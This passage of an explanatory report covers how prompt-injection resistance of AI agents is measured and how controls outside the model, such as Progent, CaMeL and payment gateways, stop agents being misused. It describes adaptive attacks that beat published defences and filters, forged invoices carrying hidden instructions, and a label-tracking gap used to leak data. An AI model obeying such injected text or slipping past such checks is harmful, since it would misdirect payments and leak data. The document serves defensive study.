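*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which an automatic safety check replaces the usual requests for the user's approval. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well this mode resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for this particular product and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs. His attack relied on how the agent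 usually gets round an error, without telling the model to do anything harmful. Both results can be correct, because the 720 runs showed only that those 72 attacks didn't work, and Rehberger used a different one.

One successful attack like his disproves the claim that no prompt injection works on the product, and no number of later failed attacks on that version can restore the claim. A failed attack is much weaker evidence.

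How much weaker depends on the chance *d* that the team would have found a serious flaw if there was one. Suppose the invented company thought beforehand that such a flaw was as likely as not. After an exercise that finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists is

(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

This is about 17% if the team would find the flaw four times in five, and 44% if it would find it only one time in five, in which case the company has paid for very little information. Nobody knows *d* exactly, but the company could estimate it roughly by planting a weakness and seeing whether the team finds it.

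Attackers vary widely in skill. The AI security company Gray Swan keeps a public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people tried to break AI models and 1,179 succeeded at least once. A developer who had hired one of the other 3,329 might have received a report of no successful attacks on a model that other contestants broke.

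What a failed attack shows also depends on the testers' budget and time. A hired team stops when its contract ends, while a fraudster can continue for as long as the possible gain seems worth the effort. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for attacks on leading models. The invented agent is allowed to send €50,000 a day, so a thief who controlled it could steal a similar sum in about a week. If the company's own exercise had two testers for three days, its clean result is evidence about attackers with far less motivation than such a thief.

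### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The best evidence of how much testing with a weak attacker can mislead is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which reports attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original reports gave attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

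The difference was that Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the defence. Many earlier tests had used a fixed collection of attacks that had worked on older models, or a general attack program with a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues' programs generate several candidate texts, score how close each comes to the goal, and use the promising ones to produce the next batch. They ran versions of this loop based on gradients (which use the model's internal calculations), reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search, and also held a competition with over 500 human participants.

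They tested several defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easy to compare defences but also to build one that handles those attacks and little else.

Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

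Filters, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe before or after the main model handles it, did only slightly better. The search beat three of the four filters in more than 90% of cases and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. The attackers' knowledge of a defense also mattered. The defense MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attackers didn't know how it worked and in 95% when they had full knowledge of it.

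These rates count an attack as successful if the search eventually broke the defence, even if it took a great many tries. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, however much computing that took. They also gave the search each filter's confidence score, which a fraudster e-mailing invoices would not normally see. An ordinary criminal would probably succeed less often than these rates suggest.

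That offers little reassurance, because the human contestants broke every defence they faced despite having limited information and feedback. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in 100%, compared with 69% for the automated search. The comparison favours the humans because several hundred people have more ideas than one person, but a company with a public e-mail address may also face several hundred attackers.

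Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. At most, it can "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and only after the testers have tried as hard as they can. They grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences they tested depend on a language model or similar classifier interpreting text correctly, so the results don't apply to a program that compares an account number with a list.

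### The arithmetic of repetition

A low success rate gives little protection against someone who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1%, a single forged invoice will almost certainly fail. A hundred give the attacker a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep the chance over a thousand attempts to 1%, the company would need *p* to be about one in 100,000. By the zero-failure bound, its testers would need roughly 300,000 trials with no successful attack to support that figure.

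The published results don't fit the convenient assumption of independence. The table compares what independence predicts with what testers observed for three of Anthropic's models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from the technology outlet VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from a system card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

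| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The observed figures are lower each time, and the gap is widest after many attempts. Large differences in difficulty between cases would produce this pattern. The formula's result rises more and more slowly as *p* increases, so averaging it over easy and hard cases always gives a lower figure than applying it to the average *p*. In an extreme case, a rate of 0.1% could mean that one type of invoice in a thousand always fools the agent and the other 999 never do. An attacker who sent one of those 999 types a thousand times would never succeed, but one who tried all thousand types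 once would find the type that works and could then use it every time.

Attempts can also depend on each other because they repeat the same attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of successful attacks may contain the same attack repeated. He reports that training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. In Gray Swan's November contest, the 1,179 successful contestants recorded 157,308 breaks, about 133 each, and it would be surprising if most of those were new ideas. A thousand failed attempts may likewise be repeats of one ineffective attack, in which case they give the company almost no evidence about whether a different attack would fail.

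But an attacker who sees why one invoice failed can write a better one, so *p* may rise from attempt to attempt, as it did in the adaptive searches. The defender can also learn, for example by blocking a sender after the fifth strange invoice. The 63% is therefore useful as a warning against trusting a small *p*, but not as a forecast.

### What counts as one attempt

Attack success rates published in late 2026 range from 0.01% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what testers count. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports both a 100% attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats (4%) for an earlier Gray Swan contest. The first figure evidently means that contestants broke every agent at least once, while the second is the share of chats with a violation.

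Gray Swan counts each user message in the November 2026 contest as an attempt. Contestants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them produced a break. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Someone who needs ten messages to break a model adds nine failures and one success to this count, so the rate per conversation could be considerably higher.

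Gray Swan's jailbreak benchmarks measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt can presumably be a whole conversation, since the benchmarks include attacks that run over several turns. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

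The newest independent figures for prompt injection come from Gray Swan, whose test gives the attacker 15 tries. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, the best model, to 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that the 15 tries are different attacks. This is a harder test than repeating one attack 15 times, but it doesn't include a person who adapts to the particular company.

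OpenAI reports the results of its own tests per attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Direct attacks come from the user, much like jailbreaks. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' invoices, and 2.87% of those attacks succeeded.

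| Model | Attack | What the rate counts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak for help with chemical weapons | Attempts, including multi-turn ones | 1.4% | Gray Swan |
| All models in the November contest | Contestants' own attacks | User messages | 2.8% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Prompt injection | Cases broken within 15 different attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica |
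| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Prompt injection | Cases broken within 15 different attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Sol | Prompt injection | Single attacks in OpenAI's tests | 2.87% | Cross |

Readers can't rank Gemini 4 Argon against GPT-6 Sol from the published numbers. Argon's 2.3% is the success rate over 15 tries, while Sol's 2.87% is the rate for a single attack. If Sol's attacks were independent, at least one of 15 attacks would succeed in 35% of cases. The real figure would probably be lower, for the reasons given above. The two tests also use different attacks.

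Reported attack success rates vary widely even for a single model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, both from OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Schneier on Security, gives 20.0% for the same model within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. A salesperson and a competitor could therefore give very different impressions of the model's security by each quoting a different one of these figures accurately.

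Results also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but one attempt in six succeeded when the model operated a screen. There, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a modest gain against a persistent attacker. Three months later, according to another VentureBeat report, an adaptive attack tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The rise could be due to a weaker model, a stronger attack or a less restricted environment.

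Defenses against known kinds of attack have improved. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is too few scenarios to show that the problem is solved, and the zero from Claude Code's commissioned test is a recent reason for caution.

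Gray Swan says it pays for its own public tests and controls the conclusions. It is not fully independent, because it also supplies the attack tool that Anthropic used on Opus 4.8 and developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA. But NVIDIA's model came last on prompt injection, which is some reassurance about Gray Swan's independence.

### Four faults that NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's red team spent six months attacking agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. Most of what it learnt was about the software around the model, whereas the attacks discussed so far mostly concerned what a model can be led to do. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four faults that recurred whatever software framework the agent used.

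- Anyone on the internal network could use the agent, even when it held the credentials of one particular employee. In the invented company, this would let a trainee in marketing talk to the payments agent.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code. An attacker who influenced the model's output could then run programs on the agent's server.
- Nothing restricted the agent's outgoing network connections, so an attacker could send data out or connect directly to the server.
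- Passwords and access keys lay in plain text where the agent could read them. The old bank login on the invented company's server is a fault of this kind.

The last fault matters most for a payment control, because a stolen bank login provides a way around the control, however good the model and the enforcement point are.

NVIDIA also reports that restricting outgoing connections made its testers' attacks slower and less reliable. The testers had to do everything through the agent, which sometimes began to refuse and had to be restarted. They could still often get the agent to reveal the passwords in the chat.

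Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. This reflects well on their access control, but it leaves the rest of the agent largely untested. A company that wants to know how the agent would behave if an attacker got past access control should give the testers authorised access for a second round.

The most common safeguard the team met was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model to check the first. The team routinely got past both. NVIDIA recommends fixed technical limits outside the model and lists one of its own products among the options, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. It does not report how many agents the team tested or how many had each fault, so the findings show that these faults recur in working agents but not how common they are elsewhere.

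### The complaint that red teams look in the wrong place

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red teaming began as a way to question plans and assumptions but has become too narrow in AI, where it is now a search for flaws in models. The paper recommends red teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, since it is too late to ask that when testing a finished product.

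System-level exercises address part of this complaint. All four of NVIDIA's faults lie outside the model. ZwillGen often finds tools with more access than they need, and approval screens that do little to restrain an agent because it can split a risky goal into steps that each look ordinary. The firm's reports separate conventional security holes, unsafe model behaviour, faults in the software that coordinates the agent, and product decisions that weaken security, which is useful because a different person has to fix each one.

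But NVIDIA and ZwillGen both start with an agent that somebody has already built, so the objection about timing still applies. Widening the term as far as the critics want would also make it less precise. A discussion about whether to build an agent can prevent a great deal of harm, but it doesn't produce an attack that someone else can repeat. If "red-teamed" could mean either that a company held such a discussion or that it tested its agent with attacks, an auditor would have to ask which the company had done.

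The invented company would have benefited from both. Its testers had to try 90 forged invoices to find one that led the agent to request a payment to the wrong account. Someone in the first planning meeting could have asked why the agent needed to fill in an account number when the company already had one on file for every approved supplier.

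## How a control outside the model stops an action

Suppose the invented company's payment program took every account number from the supplier records and ignored the one the agent filled in. At worst, the forged invoice that worked on the ninetieth try would then have sent money to the real supplier, without the program having to detect the forgery. Computer security specialists had worked on checks of this kind for decades before language models existed, and most of what makes such a check trustworthy comes from that work.

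### What makes a check trustworthy

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that decides on every attempt by a program to use protected data. He set three requirements for it:

- It is always invoked, so no access happens without it.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it controls can't change it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

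The company's enforcement point should meet all three requirements for bank transfers. It fails the first as long as the old bank login on the agent's server still works, because the agent could use that login to bypass it. Making the enforcement point tamper-proof means protecting its data as well as its code. Otherwise, an agent with a tool for updating supplier details could enter a thief's account number in the records and then request a transfer that passes every check. The smallness requirement favours a few hundred lines of code that compare numbers over a language model, because two people could read the code in an afternoon but nobody can read a model that way.

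Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder added a set of design principles in 1975. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object against current authority, and they advised being suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering an earlier answer. Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 90 sources, applies both principles to each tool call. It breaks least privilege down into which tools the agent has, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments are allowed, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent receives. For example, the payments agent needs the transfer tool but not one that edits supplier records.

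Fred Schneider of Cornell University showed in 2000 that a monitor cannot enforce every policy if all it can do is watch a program run and halt it before a forbidden step. It can enforce a policy only if every run that breaks the policy has a finite beginning that already breaks it, however the run continues. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. "No transfer above €10,000" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a transfer of €12,000 can bring the run back within the policy. The daily limit of €50,000 is also a safety property, but the monitor must keep a running total to enforce it.

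"The company eventually pays every matched invoice" is not a safety property, because an unpaid invoice might still be paid later. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from computer security work, where an agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. A 30-day payment deadline helps only a little, because a monitor can detect the breach on day 31, but halting the agent then doesn't pay the supplier. An enforcement point can therefore support the claim that no unauthorised transfer left, but it can't guarantee that the authorised transfers did.

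### A refused transfer, step by step

On 14 November, the invented company receives an invoice for €48,000 in the name of an approved supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The thief has copied the order number from a genuine invoice, so the agent counts this one as matched and requests the transfer. The company has already released one payment of €9,600 that day. Version 7 of the payment rules is in force. A draft of version 8, which would raise the limit to €25,000 per invoice, is waiting for the finance director's signature.

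The enforcement point receives the tool call and runs six checks before it contacts the bank.

| Check | What the program compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The credential sent with the request, and the one issued to the payments agent | Pass |
| Rule version | The rules the program has loaded, and the latest signed version (7) | Pass |
| Delegation | The requested action, and the actions the director's statement allows this agent | Pass |
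| Expiry | 14 November, and the end date of 31 December | Pass |
| Amount | €48,000 and the €10,000 limit; €57,600 for the day and the €50,000 limit | Fail on both |
| Payee | The account number in the request, and the one in the supplier's record | Fail |

The program refuses the transfer, stores a decision record and returns a refusal to the agent. It sends nothing to the bank, so the bank's ledger shows the same balance and last entry as before. The refusal message alone wouldn't prove that no payment was made, since a faulty program could send the payment and then report that it had refused.

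Four of the six checks passed, so a system that looked only at credentials and dates would have paid the thief. Ibrahim and Li (2026) make the same separation in *Overlaying Governance*, where their requirements for agent authorisation include checking each action, at the time of the request, against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it. They treat a delegation as a contract with conditions, such as an expiry time or a particular network, and require it to narrow whenever one agent passes work to another. Ordinary access tokens suit this poorly because their contents stay fixed after issue.

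The program should run all six checks even after one fails, because the person who investigates will need the other results to judge what happened. A request for €12,000 to the right account probably means a large order, while a request for €48,000 to a new account suggests fraud.

After the refusal, the agent might try five transfers of €9,600 instead. The payee check would refuse each one. If the account had been the supplier's own, the four transfers that fit within the daily limit would have passed. Harm that permitted actions cause in combination needs a different remedy.

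### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing records. When a customer asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, it overwrote the billing records. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else.

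An agent that reads strangers' e-mail while holding a bank credential is in the same position as the compiler. Surapani and colleagues describe one way an e-mail could trigger a payment. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without telling it that the task was read-only. The sub-agent sends a payment request with a valid credential, and the payment service carries it out because it can't tell that the request originated in an e-mail.

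The survey arranges the people, organisations and systems involved in five layers to show where the authority went wrong. People are at layer 0, the organisation that runs the agent is at layer 1, the main agent is at layer 2, its sub-agents are at layer 3, and the tools and services are at layer 4. Authority starts with people and should only shrink as it passes from one layer to the next. In the invented company, the finance director is at layer 0, the payments agent is at layer 2, and the bank and the mailbox are at layer 4.

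The mailbox is difficult to handle because the agent needs permission to read it and it contains text from strangers. The survey's design therefore keeps one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of information came from. The check before a tool call needs both, because a transfer can be within the agent's authority and still come from an instruction that a stranger wrote.

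Current products tend to provide only part of this. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, according to the survey, every call passes through a permission check, but the credential identifies the agent's role, not the person whose task it is doing. The check can stop an agent from using a tool outside that role, but it can't verify that the user asked for a particular payment.

A more thorough remedy is to avoid granting broad authority. In an object-capability system, a component can act only on things it holds a specific reference to, and the reference itself is the permission. The part of the payments agent that reads invoices would hold a reference to the mailbox but none to the bank, so instructions in an invoice could not make it send a payment. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach from end to end.

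### Four places for the check

The company could put its rule about payments in the system prompt, give it to a second model that judges each call, build it into a gateway between the agent and its tools, or have the bank apply it. The level of protection would depend on which of these it chose, even if the wording of the rule were almost the same in each.

| Place | What the decision can draw on | Who can influence it | What can go round it |
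|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Everything the agent reads, including the invoice | Anyone whose text reaches the agent | The agent's own output, if it doesn't follow the prompt |
| A model judging the call | The proposed call and whatever context the company supplies | Anyone whose text reaches the judging model | Text that misleads both models; calls that never reach the judge |
| Tool gateway | The tool, its fields, the credential and the company's records | Whoever can change the program, rules or records | The old bank login; the folder of payment files; code that contacts the bank directly |
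| The bank's own service | The credential, amount and payee | Bank staff; whoever may change the company's settings at the bank | An account at another bank |

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much a control's location matters. The researchers wrote a policy for agents and tested it once as part of the prompt and once as a guard that could stop tool calls. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini and faced 100 malicious tasks and 50 legitimate ones. Without any defence, 22% of the malicious tasks succeeded. That rate fell to 17% with the policy in the prompt and to 4% with the enforced guard.

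On 100 tasks, the difference between 22% and 17% could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 4% is too large to be. Placing the guard outside the model may not explain the whole drop, since the full guard also keeps a history of earlier steps and inspects risky scripts, which a prompt can't do.

In AIRGuard, each grant of authority has an issuer, a recipient, a scope, a lifetime, a list of permitted kinds of action, and a default for anything not on the list. A web page or tool output never counts as an issuer, so an invoice can supply an account number but not permission to make the payment. AIRGuard also estimates how risky an action is. It can use this estimate to treat the action more strictly, but never to allow an action outside the granted authority.

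Most of the remaining failures arise in the estimate. In another benchmark with 91 attacks, 8 succeeded against the guarded GPT-5.4-mini and 9 against the guarded GPT-5.3-codex. The guard failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous in 5 of the 8 and 6 of the 9. It also has no effect on code that runs outside it, or on side effects hidden inside a tool.

A second model judging each call is better than a prompt in one respect, because software can enforce its verdict. But the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues got past similar filters most of the time. A judging model can still help with cases that no fixed rule covers, such as an odd description on an otherwise valid invoice.

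Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a check placed closer to the protected resource has more power to block an action but less information about the task. In their example, a calendar assistant has to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary data to an outside address. A wrapper around the e-mail tool can read the address but can't detect that the request came from an invitation. The e-mail service has only a valid credential and an outside recipient to check, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. A guard that tracks the whole task can make the right decision, but only the e-mail service can stop a message that bypasses the guard.

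The survey therefore recommends several layers. For the invented company, the gateway is the natural place to run all six checks, because it can read the supplier records and the signed statement. The bank should also have its own list of permitted payees and a limit on the account. These controls are cruder, but they also apply to the forgotten login.

### Progent and its rules for tool calls

In the invented company, people wrote the rules once for one kind of task. A general assistant may get a different task every few minutes, and nobody will write new rules for each one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules and an ordinary program to enforce them.

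Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For the payments agent, a rule could allow transfers when the amount is at most €10,000 and the account is on a given list. When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the call without using a language model, applying the forbidding rules first and then the allowing ones. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and returns an explanation so that the agent can try another way to finish its task.

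A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. For example, the user might ask the agent to carry out a to-do list in an e-mail, and no one can tell which tools the list requires until the agent opens the e-mail. An attacker could also try to get a permission added through such a change.

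Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that *P*′ allows nothing that *P* did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this for every tool and all possible arguments. A change from "up to €10,000 to any listed account" to "up to €9,600 to this one account" passes if the account is on the list. Adding an unlisted account fails, because the new policy would allow a payment of €1 to it and the old one would not. Any such expansion needs approval.

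Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can never grow without approval. It doesn't establish that the first policy was right, that the person who approves an expansion chooses well, or that a permitted call is harmless. The conditions apply only to the arguments of the current call, so a daily limit would need a separate counter or a new policy after every payment. And because Progent accepts every change that narrows the policy, hidden text that fools the model could still remove permissions, which wouldn't help a thief but might help someone who wants to stop the company's payments.

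The guarantee also assumes that the attacker, who may control anything the tools return, can't alter the agent's model or system prompt. The user's request must be honest, and every action must pass through Progent. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through it, so each of these tools could be a way around its checks.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but the rate also fell for agents that already resisted attacks better. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, it fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

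The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. This is a fair worst case, but it means that these headline figures don't measure the guarantee, and the 1.0% reflects how well a language model writes policies. The rate was 2.5% with the first policy fixed for the whole task, and zero with a careful person reviewing the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so that person would have had few to review.

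*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the guarantee is only as good as the policies, that people make mistakes when writing them, and that a malicious tool result may lead to looser rules. Comparing policies addresses the last problem as long as someone actually reviews the expansions. Mistakes remain a problem, as the ASB results illustrate. Most of the attacks that got through used tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools, and the model had allowed them. Rules written by people who knew the tools better reduced the attack success rate to zero.

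### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

Progent lets the same model read the user's request and the attacker's text, then limits what that model can do. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the attacker's text away from the model that plans. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use one privileged model and one quarantined model.

The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. For an invoice, the plan might be:

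```
invoice = read_invoice("4471")
account = ask_quarantined_model("account number", invoice)
release_transfer(supplier, account, 9600)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line and makes the tool calls. If invoice 4471 contains hidden instructions to send a second payment, they may affect the quarantined model's output, but the model can only return a value for `account`. The plan has one transfer, and nothing in the invoice can add another.

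The invoice can still supply a false account number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) stresses that separating the two models doesn't by itself protect the data passed to a tool. CaMeL therefore labels every value, and Nikolaou and colleagues describe these labels as a record of where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call. The company's policy could require that the account number come from the supplier records. The interpreter would then refuse the transfer, even if the number looked normal, because the label on `account` shows that it came from an e-mailed invoice.

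If the interpreter works correctly, untrusted text can't change which tools the plan calls, except where the plan makes a step depend on a value taken from that text. Protection against false values depends on the policies and labels. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request and the output of some tools are trustworthy. It can't handle a task whose steps are written in untrusted material, such as "do whatever the supplier's e-mail asks".

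*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts the computer resources a program can use. A sandbox that lets a program send e-mail also lets it e-mail stolen data, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from.

Papers differ on how well agents complete tasks under CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while agents performed comparably on their tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching on the policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed. They were comparing it with their own system, so they had an interest in the result. But the finding is plausible, because paying a bill often means using an account number from a document, which a strict policy refuses to allow. The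 banking result is more relevant to a payments agent, and results for CaMeL without its policy checks are little evidence of protection against false account numbers.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the labels. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "approved" and changes it to "hold" if the quarantined model reports a discrepancy. If hidden text in the invoice causes that model to report none, the variable never changes. CaMeL follows a single run and updates a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so "approved" would keep its trusted label even though the invoice determined the outcome. Any monitor that follows a single run has this gap, because it doesn't record assignments on the branch that was skipped. The example that Garby and colleagues give uses the gap to leak whether a customer is rich.

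CaMeL can also leak data through the ordinary Python loop that restarts it after a refusal, because the label tracking doesn't cover that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its label tracking is sound, which its developers named as important further work. CaMeL still separates plan from data despite these gaps, but "secure by design" is too strong a description of the whole system.

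CaMeL's main idea is useful to the invented company even without CaMeL's software. The company's task has the same steps every time, so a programmer can write the plan once and use a model only to read invoices.

### Approving exact contents

Some payments need a person's approval. When the company has a genuine rush order for €14,000, the finance director can approve the payment as an exception. If the system records the approval only as a "yes" next to the agent's request, the agent might change the account number afterwards and the approval would still appear to apply.

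To prevent this, the enforcement point can bind the approval to the exact contents of the payment. It puts the supplier, account number, amount, currency, invoice number, rule version and expiry time into a fixed format and calculates a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any field changes. The director signs this hash. Just before release, the program recalculates the hash from the actual payment and blocks the payment if the two hashes differ. It also marks the approval as used so that one signature can't release the same payment twice.

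The director has to see the same fields that the program hashes. If she sees only the agent's summary, she may sign a correct hash of a fraudulent payment, like the employee in Sotiropoulos's example who relied on an assistant with a corrupted memory. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" repeats the confused deputy problem with a person as the deputy, because that person can't tell what authority they are granting. They recommend showing the action, its arguments, the sources that influenced it and the limits of the delegation, with options to approve once, narrow the request or refuse. They also warn that too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically.

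### Changes between the check and the payment

An approved action can become wrong before it is carried out. Suppose the enforcement point compares the account number with the supplier's record and approves the payment, and a separate program then looks up the account to build the bank order. If someone edits the record between the check and the lookup, the money goes to an account that the enforcement point never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The simplest repair is to send the bank the exact values that passed the check instead of looking them up again.

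The daily limit has a similar weakness. Suppose the company has released €38,400 today, and two requests for €9,600 arrive together. Each payment alone would bring the total to €48,000, so both pass the check, and the day ends at €57,600. To prevent this, the program has to check the limit and reserve the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

An agent's authority can also end while a payment is waiting to be sent. If the director withdraws the agent's authority at noon, a transfer approved at eleven may still be in the file that the bank collects that night. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay, and note that a credential can remain valid after its task has ended. The company needs to check authority again when the file leaves, and be able to remove payments that are no longer authorised.

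### Failing closed and refusing good work

An enforcement point fails closed if it releases nothing when it can't complete a check. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this default, and Progent follows it when no rule matches. If the supplier database is down, the enforcement point holds the company's payments. Failing open would let suppliers be paid during the outage, but an attacker who could cause an outage could then bypass every check.

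A lost reply from the bank is harder to handle. If the enforcement point sends a transfer and gets no reply, the payment may or may not have gone out, and sending it again could pay the supplier twice. The enforcement point should give each payment a unique reference that the bank will accept only once, and check the ledger before trying again.

Strict checks also block some legitimate work. With AIRGuard enforced, GPT-5.4-mini completed 75% of the legitimate tasks, down from 86% without it. With only 50 tasks, that drop alone could be due to chance, but the other three models Qin and colleagues tested on them also lost between 12 and 18 percentage points. On the other benchmark, the loss was at most 4 points. Two rival defences did worse on the 50 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 94% of them without a defence, 76% with AIRGuard, 52% with ARGUS and 42% with MELON.

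Suppose the payments agent makes 1,500 proper requests a month and the enforcement point wrongly refuses 2% of them. It then refuses 30 proper requests a month, along with the three improper ones estimated from the agent's failure rate. A clerk who reviews all 33 will find that ten out of eleven were proper, and after a few months he may start releasing them without checking. Updating supplier records would help more than loosening the limits, because many wrongful refusals probably come from outdated records.

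Staff who find a control too slow may also look for a way round it. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy procedures lead people to set up agents without telling anyone, using shared keys and personal logins. In the invented company, a clerk who has forty late payments and the old bank password could get round the control in the same way.

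## What an auditor needs before relying on a control

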